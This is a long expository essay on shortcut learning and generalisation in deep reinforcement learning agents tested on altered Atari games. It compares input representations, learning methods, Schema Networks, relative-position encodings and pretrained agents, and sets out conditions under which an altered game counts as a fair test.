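If knowledge of objects can come from experience, as Hansen and colleagues argue, an agent's failure on altered games may reflect narrow training more than a flaw in its design, which helps the agent's defenders. Comparing it with a 33-year-old, the average age in the 2025 study, then means comparing experience of one game with three decades of varied experience. But the same view gives defenders no reason to expect an agent that has only played one game to succeed. If flexible play comes from broad experience, critics are right that this agent lacks that flexibility.

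### Controlling for knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can raise it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. To make a comparison fair, test designers should therefore state what knowledge the test assumes and limit how much practice the system has had. For comparisons with people, Chollet recommends tasks that need only knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as basic number and geometry and the ideas that objects persist, that they affect each other by contact, and that agents pursue goals.

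The 2025 experiment doesn't meet these conditions. The agents had played the original game for about 926 hours, roughly 2,000 times as long as the human participants, who had far more experience of everything else. These differences can't be offset against each other, because there is no way to work out how many hours of Freeway equal an hour of crossing real roads.

Some of the alterations come closer to Chollet's standard than others. LazyEnemy requires little more than knowing that a ball bounces off what it touches. Stopped cars in Freeway are easier for someone who knows about traffic, and the rescue in Kangaroo is easier for someone who recognises a mother and her young. A person's success on LazyEnemy is therefore better evidence of what a learner that assumes little could do, but the participants played Pong poorly, which makes this result hard to use.

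Madan, by contrast, does not object to agents having far more training than people, because evolution has prepared human brains and bodies in ways that are hard to express as hours of practice. Madan focuses instead on how the agent makes decisions when researchers test it. That is enough for asking whether a Pong agent follows the ball or the opponent, which researchers can find out without human players. Chollet's controls become necessary when a critic claims that agents are less intelligent than people. The title of the 2025 paper seems to make that claim, but a note on its first page defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily.

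A closer comparison could combine these studies. People would learn a game with disguised pictures and physics, as in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, until they played about as well as the agent. Half would then continue with the same game, and half would switch to an altered version without being told what had changed. The researchers would score the first episode after this point separately from later ones. If people still adapted, their advantage would come less from recognising familiar things than from how they had learned the game. None of the studies described here tried this.

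## How an agent's built-in assumptions decide what it learns

An untrained network has none of the outside knowledge that people bring to a game, but the form of its input, the structure of its layers and the rule that adjusts it during training all make some policies easier to learn than others. When many policies would earn the same score on one fixed game, these sources of inductive bias help determine which one the agent learns.

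### What ordinary networks favour

Training changes a network in small steps, each meant to reduce its errors a little. A cue that is easy to extract from the input starts to help early. Once the agent can get most of the available reward by using that cue, a harder one can add little, so further training changes the network very little. Ordinary networks therefore tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, which researchers call simplicity bias.

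*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why Pong agents copy the opponent. It cites Hermann and colleagues, who found that networks rely on the feature that is easiest to decode, even if another feature distinguishes the cases better. Following the ball is as simple a rule as copying the opponent, but the opponent's paddle is easier to see than the flickering ball, so a network can probably locate the paddle sooner.

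Relying on a simple cue that an alteration can break is shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe the problem generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from familiar hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

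Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a related problem called observational overfitting, in which a reinforcement learning agent relies on parts of the picture that correlate with reward in training but have no effect on the game. In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, for example, an agent's choices depended on the timer and the background scenery, both of which change as the player advances. The boxer's colour in Boxing fits this description well, but the opponent's paddle in Pong fits it less well because the opponent affects the game.

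Even the learning method and the data together may not determine what a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and other random parts of training. The models in a group did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on changed data, such as distorted pictures. The researchers called this underspecification. One agent's failure on an altered game may therefore partly reflect chance, and another run of the same training might have produced an agent that passed.

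### Six ways to show an agent the same game

Blüml and colleagues tested how much the form of the input matters by training PPO agents on ordinary Pong with six inputs. One was the usual greyscale picture. Four were masks, which black out the background. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace every object with a white rectangle, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate picture. The last, the semantic vector, was a list of numbers, such as the objects' positions.

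Every agent reached the maximum of 21 points on ordinary Pong. The researchers then tested them on LazyEnemy:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Interval for LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture | 21 | −4.4 | −11 to 0 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 20 to 20 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | −2 to 20 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 3 to 14 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | −1 to 20 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21.0 | −21 to −21 |

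The agent with the list of positions did worst, losing every point. So giving an agent objects instead of pixels does not by itself prevent the shortcut, and may even make it easier, since the opponent's height is one of only a few numbers in the list. An agent given masks still receives a picture, which it processes with a convolutional network that combines neighbouring parts of the picture first. Blüml and colleagues think this makes the ball more useful to the agent, because the ball is the object that meets the paddle. The greyscale agent also had a convolutional network, so the masks must have contributed too.

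The wide intervals for binary masks and planes suggest that different training runs produced different policies, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. Some agents probably learned to follow the ball and others to rely partly on the opponent.

Masks do not help everywhere. In River Raid, agents given the greyscale picture and agents given masks all scored between 7,800 and 8,200 points on the original game. On Linear River, an altered version, the greyscale agent scored 6,689 and the masked agents only 2,705 to 2,932. The masks had removed the river from the picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, they removed the maze, yet the masked agents scored 4,549 to 7,188 points on the original, against 3,174 for the greyscale agent. An agent can play without seeing the walls if they are always in the same places, but it then has no direct way to see that a tester has moved them.

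Across several games, Blüml and colleagues found that masks helped mainly when a game's appearance changed. Changes to the rules, such as different car movements in Freeway, still caused large drops in performance.

### What different learning methods attend to

The learning method can also affect which objects an agent relies on. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Atari games, using the same network structure. Two of them, the deep Q-network and its variant QR-DQN, estimate the future reward of each action and learn from stored experience. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly and learn from recent play.

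To find out what influenced the agents' choices, the researchers worked backwards from the network's output, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that had contributed to it, until every pixel had a share. They then added up the shares of the pixels in each object and averaged each object's total over a fixed set of 50 screens. They call an object's share the agent's "attention" to it. They repeated the measurement throughout training to see how attention changed.

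In Breakout, attention to the bricks and the score fell early in training under all four methods, and attention to the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. But by the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention from the deep Q-network and QR-DQN and only about 20% from A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The scores of the deep Q-network and QR-DQN fell almost to zero, while those of A2C and PPO barely changed. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which had received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the four. Before the changes, the deep Q-network had scored only about 200 points, but QR-DQN had scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, so a lower score in training cannot explain QR-DQN's failure.

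The researchers trace part of the difference to the store of old experience, which keeps screens with many bricks in the training data. Nobody deliberately built in this preference. The researchers also treat each method and its settings as one unit, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the learning rule alone.

Attention measurements can mislead, as the Pong network's heat maps did, so they need such behavioural tests. Beylier and colleagues cite a review by Atrey and colleagues (2020), which found that researchers had checked only 7% of their claims about heat maps by experiment.

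In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues added another ball to their own version of Pong. The extra ball earned the agents no reward, but training did not fully remove their habit of attending to it. In later trials, agents that could reach only one of the two balls sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

### How Schema Networks learn and plan

A designer can build assumptions about objects and causes into an agent instead of relying on whatever preferences an ordinary network happens to have. An early example is Schema Networks, the system that Vicarious compared with the Breakout agent (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, *Schema Networks*, 2017). It learns rules that predict what will happen next and uses them to plan, rather than learning a policy.

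The input is a list of entities, each with attributes that are present or absent. In the Breakout experiments, each pixel of an object was an entity, and its attributes identified it as a specific part of a brick or the paddle, or as part of the wall or the ball.

A schema is a small rule that predicts an attribute or a reward at the next step from a few present conditions. Vicarious gives the example of a rule that the paddle will move left if the player chooses "left" and there is empty space on that side. All of a schema's conditions must hold for it to apply, but any one applicable schema is enough to predict the event. If xᵢ is 1 when condition i holds and 0 otherwise, and Sₖ is the set of conditions in schema k, the prediction is

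y = OR over all k of (AND over all i in Sₖ of xᵢ)

Learning searches for a set of schemas that minimises

(share of wrong predictions) + C × (total number of conditions)

The constant C is the penalty for each condition. With C = 0.001, for example, an extra condition is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. An exact search would take too long, so Kansky and colleagues add one schema at a time. Each new schema must never predict an event that didn't happen, and must explain some events that the earlier ones missed. The program then removes every unnecessary condition from the schema.

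In Schema Networks, each rule, or schema, involves only an entity and its close neighbours, and it applies anywhere on the screen. The designers thus assumed that causes are nearby and that the rules are the same everywhere. Training on ordinary Breakout can't show whether a rule depends on the paddle or on the paddle's row on the screen. The design of Schema Networks excludes the second possibility before training begins, because a schema cannot refer to a row.

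To choose its actions, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts forward over a limited number of steps to find rewards that might be within reach.
2. It selects the earliest positive reward and works backwards through the schemas to find actions that would bring it about. If it finds none, it tries the next reward.
3. It looks for a way to reach this reward while avoiding as many penalties as possible.
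4. It carries out the actions and plans again.

The first step is approximate, so it may treat a reward as reachable even if reaching it would require an object to be in two places at once. The backward search in the second step then rules that reward out.

### The Breakout versions and the scores

Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C on their own version of Breakout. They trained A3C on the standard game for 200,000 frames and Schema Networks on a smaller game, Mini Breakout, for 100,000 frames. Both then played four altered versions without further training:

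- Offset Paddle raises the paddle by a few pixels.
- Middle Wall adds a wall that the player has to aim around.
- Random Target has a single group of bricks that disappears when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else.
- Juggling has three balls and no bricks, and a perfect player would never drop a ball.

One group of A3C agents received only the image. Another also received 34 extra channels, which are additional layers of the picture showing the types of objects and the parts of the paddle. These are the average scores per episode:

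| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random Target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Another experiment tested whether the systems had learned what causes a reward. In training, hitting a brick earned or lost a point depending on its colour, and the losing bricks appeared in random positions. In the test, all the losing bricks were on one side. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 points, A3C with object channels 1.55 and A3C with the image alone −3.80. Schema Networks tended to aim for the side with the point-earning bricks, while A3C showed no preference. Scores varied widely between episodes, so this result is less decisive than the one for the raised paddle.

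### Whether the comparison was fair

The largest gap in the evidence is A3C's missing score on standard Breakout. Without it, nobody can calculate how far A3C's score fell when the game changed, or rule out that it never learned the original properly. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual number for Atari, and Vicarious reports expert scores but gives no figures.

Poor training is probably not the whole explanation, however. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent played ordinary Breakout well but also failed on their altered versions. Vicarious also published scores for its own version of Space Invaders, this time including the unaltered game, where A3C averaged 44.2 points out of a possible 50 and Schema Networks averaged 46.5. With the bunkers 3% higher, A3C fell to 34.5 and Schema Networks only to 45.4. A3C lost more, but it kept over three quarters of its score, a much milder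 failure than the Breakout results suggest.

Some of the choices favoured A3C. Kansky and colleagues averaged the best two of its five training runs, but all five runs of Schema Networks. They also gave A3C the object channels to make the inputs more equal. The channels raised A3C's score with the offset paddle but did not help with the middle wall or the random target, so the advantage of Schema Networks cannot come from object labels alone.

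Schema Networks had other advantages over A3C. Their rules applied everywhere on the screen, and they could make new plans during the test. The game also suited them, since it was deterministic and the system always had the exact position of each part of each object. At the time, the learning procedure could not handle contradictory examples, in which the same situation led to different outcomes.

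The altered versions also fitted the designers' assumptions. Most rearranged the game but kept the way objects move and bounce, so the rules learned in training remained true. If a tester had changed those rules, such as by letting the ball pass through the paddle, Schema Networks would have planned with false predictions. The experiment is good evidence that assumptions about objects and causes can help an agent cope with changes of layout, but it doesn't test changes to the causes themselves.

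### Objects and relative positions

The 2025 comparison with human players also tested agents with built-in objects on the same 15 alterations, with mixed results. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents with decision trees, which use the same design as the readable Pong agents, lost less than 30% of their performance on nine games. Changes of colour hardly affected any of the object-based agents, because either their input left out colour or the masks reduced its influence. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses.

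One possible reason is the way such agents usually describe positions. If an agent receives each object's location on the screen, "the target is five pixels to my right" looks different in every part of the screen, and the agent has to learn the right response many times over. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure every position from one chosen object, called the anchor, which in Atari games is usually the player. If pᵢ is the position of object i and p₀ that of the anchor, the agent receives

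dᵢ = pᵢ − p₀

and velocities relative to the anchor in the same way. If everything on the screen moves by the same amount t, nothing changes for the agent:

(pᵢ + t) − (p₀ + t) = pᵢ − p₀

Assuming that only the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's matters can determine how an agent acts in positions it never saw in training. Suppose the ball and paddle can each be at 100 heights, which gives 10,000 combinations but only 199 differences. Suppose also that training covers 2,000 combinations and the agent has three actions. An agent that treats each combination separately could take any action in the other 8,000, so 3^8,000 policies are consistent with its play in training. If the 2,000 combinations include all 199 differences, an agent that uses only the difference has just one such policy.

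Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames. The object-based agents used either a simple network or a transformer, which can relate each object to every other. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. The score losses are from HackAtari's altered games and from the original games with the whole picture shifted.

| Agent | Score on original games | Loss on altered games | Loss on shifted picture |
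|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

Relative positions helped both networks, although a few games, such as Asterix, account for much of the transformer's higher score. The agent that learned from pixels lost only 7% on the altered games, far less than similar agents in the 2025 comparison. The two studies used different games and alterations, and the average loss depends heavily on which ones testers include. Delfosse and colleagues again found that PPO agents did worse on most altered versions in a set of 15 games, this time using JAXtari's rewritten games. Several agents that learned from pixels failed even when the researchers only replaced the images or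 made the game simpler.

Choosing the anchor takes knowledge of the game, because it has to be an object that matters for the decision. Derstroff and colleagues showed this in Tag, a game they made in which the agent must catch a moving target while ignoring others. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object, both fewer than the 1.8 it made with screen positions. Measuring from the landmark also makes the agent immune to shifts of the whole scene, so that immunity can't explain the improvement from using the player or target.

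Relative positions do not resolve the ambiguity in Pong either. An agent that measures everything from its own paddle still receives the same two cues as in the toy version of the game, the relative heights of the ball and the opponent. The assumption prevents the agent from confusing a paddle with a place on the screen, but gives it no reason to prefer the ball to the opponent.

### Agents that start from pretrained models

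Designers can also supply knowledge by training part of an agent beforehand on other data. In *Combining Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) took this data from the original game. They recorded a million frames of random play and used them to train several vision modules, for example to separate moving objects or find key points in the picture. They then froze these modules and trained a policy on their output.

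The resulting agent averaged 13.6 points on LazyEnemy, compared with −12.6 for an ordinary PPO agent in the earlier *HackAtari* experiments. On versions of Breakout with new colours, it scored about 45, against about 13 for ordinary PPO, though both had scored far higher on the original colours. The improvement came from learning to describe the screen separately from learning what earns a reward. It did not depend on experience of other games, because the modules had been trained on only the one game. When the researchers trained the same modules from scratch together with the policy, the agent could not play even ordinary Pong, averaging −20.3.

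Knowledge learned from other images doesn't necessarily help an agent. Piccoli and colleagues also tested an agent that received information about the screen only through Swin, a large vision model trained on other images. It lost every point in ordinary Pong, and they suggest that Atari screens were too unlike Swin's training data.

The defence that an agent saw only one game does not apply to agents trained on many. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On games outside this collection, its task success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. It is also the best case, and a comparison with training from scratch measures the benefit of pretraining more than zero-shot play. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports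 good results on unfamiliar browser games and on the shooting game Doom, but its browser-game results count only the best of at least five runs, so they do not show how reliably the agent plays.

General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text bring even broader knowledge. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), the language model GPT-4o scored 21 points in Freeway without any training on the game, compared with 29.6 for a human player. Rainbow, a stronger successor to the deep Q-network, scored 8 after 250,000 training steps and 32 after 2.5 million. But Freeway is a weak test because an agent can play it by pressing "up" at every step.

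*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these models on 20 ordinary Atari games. The models received the rules and controls in writing, and the game paused while they chose their next moves. For 16 of the games, agents trained only on that game were available, and they came first on 14. The general models rarely misunderstood the rules. They more often misjudged how things were moving, and they correctly answered only 47% to 74% of simple questions about motion. In one game of Freeway, GPT-5.4 said a car was to the chicken's right after it had already passed to the left.

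These models have knowledge of what the game is about but play it poorly, whereas the specialised agents that fail on altered games play the original well with only the score to indicate the aim. Newer models may do better. Such models have probably been trained on descriptions of Atari games, so the games are not entirely new to them. Fu and colleagues did not alter the games, so their results do not show whether broad knowledge helps when the rules change. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to test this, but have not run the experiment.

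Broad knowledge does not prevent a model from learning a shortcut when its final training and the standard test both reward it. In robotics, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that control a robot arm from camera pictures and written instructions. The models scored well on a standard set of tasks but were brittle to changes in conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting or the positions of objects. Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. A model can do this and still succeed if the scene alone reveals which task to perform.

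### Whether the objection moves to the designer

In most of these successes, a person supplied something that the training game lacked. Kansky and colleagues labelled the parts of the paddle, and Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchor. The designers of the readable Pong agents removed the opponent from the input after discovering that the agents were copying it. Defenders can say that such agents were no better than the others at working out what mattered, because their designers had done it for them.

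An agent's success on altered versions of a game does not prove that the original game contained all the necessary information, because the agent's built-in assumptions may have supplied some of it. This objection is strongest when an assumption already determines the result of the test. For example, an agent that cannot receive the opponent's position will pass a test with an invisible opponent, but that result is little evidence of how it would cope with any other change.

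The reply is weaker when the built-in assumptions are general. Vicarious used schemas in Breakout, Space Invaders and the puzzle game Sokoban, with some engineering changes between games. The rule that causes are nearby and work the same way everywhere was not designed for one particular alteration. Relative positions are an intermediate case, because the formula is the same for every game but a person chooses the anchor. The masks were also general, but although they helped in Pong, they removed information the agent needed in River Raid.

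Designers of ordinary agents also chose the greyscale picture, the convolutional network and the store of old experience, and these choices affect which cue an agent learns. An agent without explicit knowledge of objects is therefore not a neutral measure of what an agent can learn from the game. Its failure may be nobody's fault, but the game did not make it inevitable. Blüml and colleagues' agent with object masks trained on the same Pong as the others and still scored 20 points on LazyEnemy.

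## Which alterations make a fair test

The masked Pong agent shows that a policy learned from one fixed game can still work on an altered version. But no policy works on every altered version. If a tester reverses the joystick or makes a level impossible to finish, an agent's failure is not evidence that it relied on a shortcut. So whether a test is fair depends on what the tester changed and what score was still possible.

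### Four kinds of alteration

In the notation of the Markov decision process, a tester can change the picture o that the agent receives in a given state, the starting states p(s), the transition rules T or the rewards R. HackAtari can do all four. Delfosse and colleagues tested examples of each on agents trained only on the original games:

| What changes | Example | Deep Q-network | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
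| Images | River Raid in a different set of colours | 14,030 → 439 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Starting state | Boxing, with the player starting in the lower right corner | 92 → 47 | 94 → 94 |
| Transition rules | Freeway, with a random car stopping for a while | 27 → 16 | 33 → 22 |
| Rewards | River Raid, with −80 points instead of 20 for shooting a fuel deposit | 14,030 → 5,530 | 17,421 → 6,756 |

The new colours in River Raid lowered scores the most, even though they left the rules unchanged. How much an alteration changes a game's rules is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's score will fall.

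Whether an alteration changes the game's state or its rules can depend on how the tester makes it. If the tester writes a new value into the console's memory once, at the reset, the program continues by its usual rules from an unusual state. If the tester rewrites the value at every step, the rules have changed, although a player may see no difference. Sometimes a single change has no lasting effect. According to *Toybox*, the enemies in Amidar seem to follow a fixed table of positions, so an enemy that a tester moves will jump to the next position in the table.

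Whether the screen reveals the change often matters more to the player. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) show in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that when the observation contains everything that affects the rules and rewards, all versions of a game form one larger game, and the version only determines where an episode starts. A new maze is visible on the first screen, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in both the old and new mazes.

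LazyEnemy, by contrast, begins with the same screen as ordinary Pong. A policy that follows the ball doesn't need to know which version it is playing, but with reversed controls the difference is crucial. Suppose a screen calls for "up" in the original game and "down" in the altered one, and an agent without memory chooses "up" with probability p. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two versions add up to

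p + (1 − p) = 1

so an agent that is always right in the original must always be wrong in the altered version. Most Atari agents are close to this case. They receive the last four screens but no record of the buttons they pressed, so they have little chance of noticing that the controls are reversed.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues classify test situations by how a player could get into them:

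- On-policy states are those that the agent reaches by following its own policy, with more than some tiny probability.
- Off-policy states are those that another policy could reach from the normal start, but the agent's own policy does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy can reach from the normal start.

They illustrate this with a small grid on which the agent has to move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the upper left corner from its fixed start, but it could still reach the goal if somebody placed it there.

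An agent does well on a set of states if two numbers are small for every state s in the set:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v̂(s) is the return the agent predicts from s, v_π(s) is the return it actually gets, v*(s) is the best possible return, and δ and β are small limits chosen by the researcher. For off-policy and unreachable states, the same test applies to every possible first action. Witty and colleagues call success on the three sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extrapolation the strictest standard, because an agent with a large enough table could visit every reachable state and memorise what to do there without generalising.

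Off-policy tests avoid much of the defenders' objection, since the game is unchanged and the agent could have visited the tested states in training. Agents may still fail these tests because of what Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, it sees the same few sequences of events, and its own routine creates correlations between observations and rewards that don't hold elsewhere in the game. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes such failures, which occur off the agent's usual path in the same environment, from failures after a change in the images, rules or rewards.

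Witty and colleagues treat a change to the transition rules as transfer learning, in which an agent adapts its knowledge to a new task. An agent that starts from an unreachable state can later return to states it knows and use its old policy there. But if the rules have changed, that policy may be wrong even in familiar states.

This is a good reason to treat changed rules with caution, but it doesn't make all of them unfair. In a game with one learning agent, the opponent's behaviour is part of T, so a lazy opponent and a ball that passes through paddles both change the transition rules. Following the ball still works against the lazy opponent, though. Whether a change is fair depends on whether it affects a rule that a good policy relies on.

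### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues created unreachable states using their own version of Amidar, in which they could adjust each enemy and each of the 88 line segments. They trained deep Q-networks on the ordinary game until the score levelled off, after about 50 million actions. The game was deterministic, and the enemies followed a fixed table.

Each off-policy test began with an opening of 100 to 900 steps. In some tests, the agent under test took over after an opening from recordings of four people, and in others after one from a differently trained agent. In a third group, the agent under test played the opening itself, took 10 or 20 random actions and then continued as usual.

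The researchers also made five alterations that produced unreachable states, and trained a separate reference agent directly on each altered version. The last column shows each reference agent's score as a percentage of the ordinary agent's score on the ordinary game.

| Alteration | Details | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment added | One new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
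| Enemy shifted | One enemy starts 1 to 20 steps further along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | One to four of the five enemies | 14% |
| Line segments filled in | One to four segments that do not touch | 77% |
| Player moved | Random free position away from the enemies | 90% |

The ordinary agent did worst when the researchers filled in segments or moved the player. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had travelled along a single segment. It also predicted much higher returns than it got. These overestimates were larger, and the episodes shorter, in the unreachable states than in the off-policy ones.

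These failures were avoidable, since reference agents trained on the same alterations reached 77% and 90% of the normal score. A low score with enemies removed is much harder to interpret and proves little by itself, because the reference agent for that version reached only 14% of the normal score. If the ordinary agent had scored 12%, it would have appeared to collapse, but its score would have been about 86% of the reference agent's. The reference score is itself puzzling, because having fewer enemies should make the game easier. It may reflect a failure of training, in which case a better agent could score far more.

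Starting each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's total reward on the openings played by people and on all five alterations. With a shifted enemy, the agent came close to matching the reference agent. Longer training slightly reduced performance on the altered versions.

This result weakens the defenders' case. The agent with random openings trained on the same single game, with the same enemies and the same board, so the ordinary agent could have learned more from that game than it did. The agent with random openings also did better when an enemy was removed or a line segment was added, although random moves cannot produce either change. Weltevrede and colleagues later built a method on the same idea, starting each training episode with a period of exploration. They argue that visiting more states breaks accidental links between what is on the screen and the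 best action, although their experiments used many training versions. The advantage in Amidar did not consistently carry over to retraining with enemies that moved by a different rule.

### Reference scores for the Atari designers' own modes

A tester who chooses the alterations can influence the result, even without meaning to. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, avoided this by testing all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway that Atari's designers had built into the games as modes and difficulty settings. The designers had created these by combining a few separate changes in every possible way. Space Invaders has five such changes: a wider cannon (which is easier to hit), moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible invaders. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions.

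The researchers trained agents on every version for 200 million steps, using a combination of Rainbow and a newer method. They then tested the agents from each game's basic version on all its other versions, with no further training. If A is the transferred agent's score and E the score of the reference agent, the normalised score is

100 × A / E

In Space Invaders, the transferred agent scored 2,168 points on the basic game and 278 with invisible invaders, a loss of 1,890 points. The reference agent, which was trained with invisible invaders, scored only 838 on that version, 1,330 less than the transferred agent's score on the basic game. Training on the altered version therefore did not prevent about 70% of the apparent loss. The transferred agent's normalised score is 100 × 278.12 / 838.10, or 33%.

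| Version | Transferred agent | Reference agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, invisible invaders | 278 | 838 | 33% |
| Space Invaders, wider cannon | 106 | 1,939 | 5% |
| Breakout, invisible wall | 22 | 247 | 9% |
| Breakout, timed | 117 | 72 | 163% |
| Freeway, thicker traffic | 0.4 | 25.8 | 1% |
| Freeway, different setback after a collision | 33.1 | 33.1 | 100% |

The raw loss can mislead, as the invisible wall in Breakout shows. The transferred agent's score fell from 265 to 22, a loss of 92%, similar to the 87% loss in Space Invaders. But the reference agent scored 247 without seeing the wall, so nearly all of the loss in Breakout was avoidable.

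This formula gives an agent credit for points that random play would also earn. If R is the score of random play on the altered version, the corrected formula is

100 × (A − R) / (E − R)

For example, if random play earned 100 points against invisible invaders, the agent's normalised score would drop from 33% to 24%.

Reference agents can also be poor players. In timed Breakout, where the aim is to clear one wall as fast as possible, the agent trained on the basic game beat the agents trained on the timed version. Rusu and colleagues stress that their reference agents are generally not close to the best possible. A high reference score proves that an altered game is learnable, but a game with a low reference score may still be learnable, as the safe version of Kangaroo also showed.

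To find out which changes mattered, the researchers used analysis of variance. This method compares the variation in scores that a change accounts for with the variation between agents playing the same version:

F = variance due to the change / unexplained variance

If a change has no effect, F should be close to 1. For the transferred agents in Space Invaders, F was 319 for the wider cannon and 6.5 for zigzagging bombs. The effect of the zigzagging bombs was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Freeway, traffic density had by far the largest effect, with an F of 1,524.

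The combined effect of the changes also differed from the sum of their separate effects. In Space Invaders, zigzagging bombs alone lowered the transferred agent's score by 924 points, and moving shields alone lowered it by 1,740. If these losses simply added up, the agent would have scored −497 with both changes, but it scored 413. Moving the shields had already removed most of its score, so the bombs could not lower it much further. A tester who makes several changes at once therefore can't tell from the result which one caused the failure.

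The statistics come from only three agents per version, the best three from a search over training settings, and Rusu and colleagues recommend relying only on the strongest effects. But their choice of alterations is unusually hard to criticise, because Atari made the alterations in the days of the console, when nobody there could have designed them to make a neural network fail.

### Seven possible conditions

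The altered game has to be solvable, because otherwise good and bad agents both fail. *Toybox* launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles. A ball launched horizontally bounces from side to side forever without touching a brick or the paddle, so the agent's score of zero at that angle doesn't measure its skill. A test can also be too easy. In *Toybox*'s version of Space Invaders, random play did fairly well, which leaves little room for good policies to outscore bad ones.

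Another condition, which answers the defenders' complaint, is that training gave the agent enough information. The training data, together with assumptions that a designer could reasonably build in, must favour a policy that works on the altered version. Requiring the data to show the right action in every test situation would be too strict, because the test would then measure only repetition. Reversed controls clearly fail the condition, since nothing in the original game suggests that "up" might mean "down". For the raised paddle in Breakout, the data alone do not favour a policy that works, but they do when combined with the modest assumption that the rules are the same everywhere on the screen.

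A zero-shot test allows no practice, so the best policy must either carry over from the original game or be one the player can work out during play. People adapted very well to the version of River Raid with restricted shooting, perhaps because they noticed that the button had stopped working or had read about the change. An agent that receives four screens and has no other memory can hardly work out the restriction by trying the button. Whether an alteration meets this condition can therefore depend on the kind of player.

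The tester should not have searched for a change that breaks the agent. Suppose an agent copes with 95% of all reasonable alterations, and a tester tries 50 of them independently. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

so a single published failure reveals little about how often the agent fails. The extreme case is an adversarial attack, which calculates a tiny disturbance of the picture to mislead one particular network. Witty and colleagues avoided such selection by drawing the positions of their changes at random. A search is still legitimate if the question is whether any failure exists, for instance when an opponent might look for one too. The tester should then report how many alterations were tried.

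Testers can also reasonably require that an alteration be plausible. Witty and colleagues advise basing alterations on the variation expected where the agent will be used, such as a newly paved road for a self-driving car. This advice is hard to apply to Atari games, because nobody needs an agent to play them. Testers could instead ask whether a designer might have released the altered game, which would allow almost everything in HackAtari and exclude screens of random pixels. An alteration can be plausible even if it could never arise in the original game. For example, no player of Amidar can start with a line segment already filled in, but that would be an ordinary feature of a slightly different game.

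An altered version can be a fair test even if people find it harder, though Delfosse and colleagues require that they don't. Freeway with thicker traffic is an example. Atari's designers meant it to be harder for people, and the reference agent scored 25.8 on it, compared with 33.1 on the basic game. But the transferred agent scored 0.4, and the extra difficulty explains only a small part of that fall. A reference agent can therefore replace a human comparison, and it avoids the problem that people bring knowledge from outside the game.

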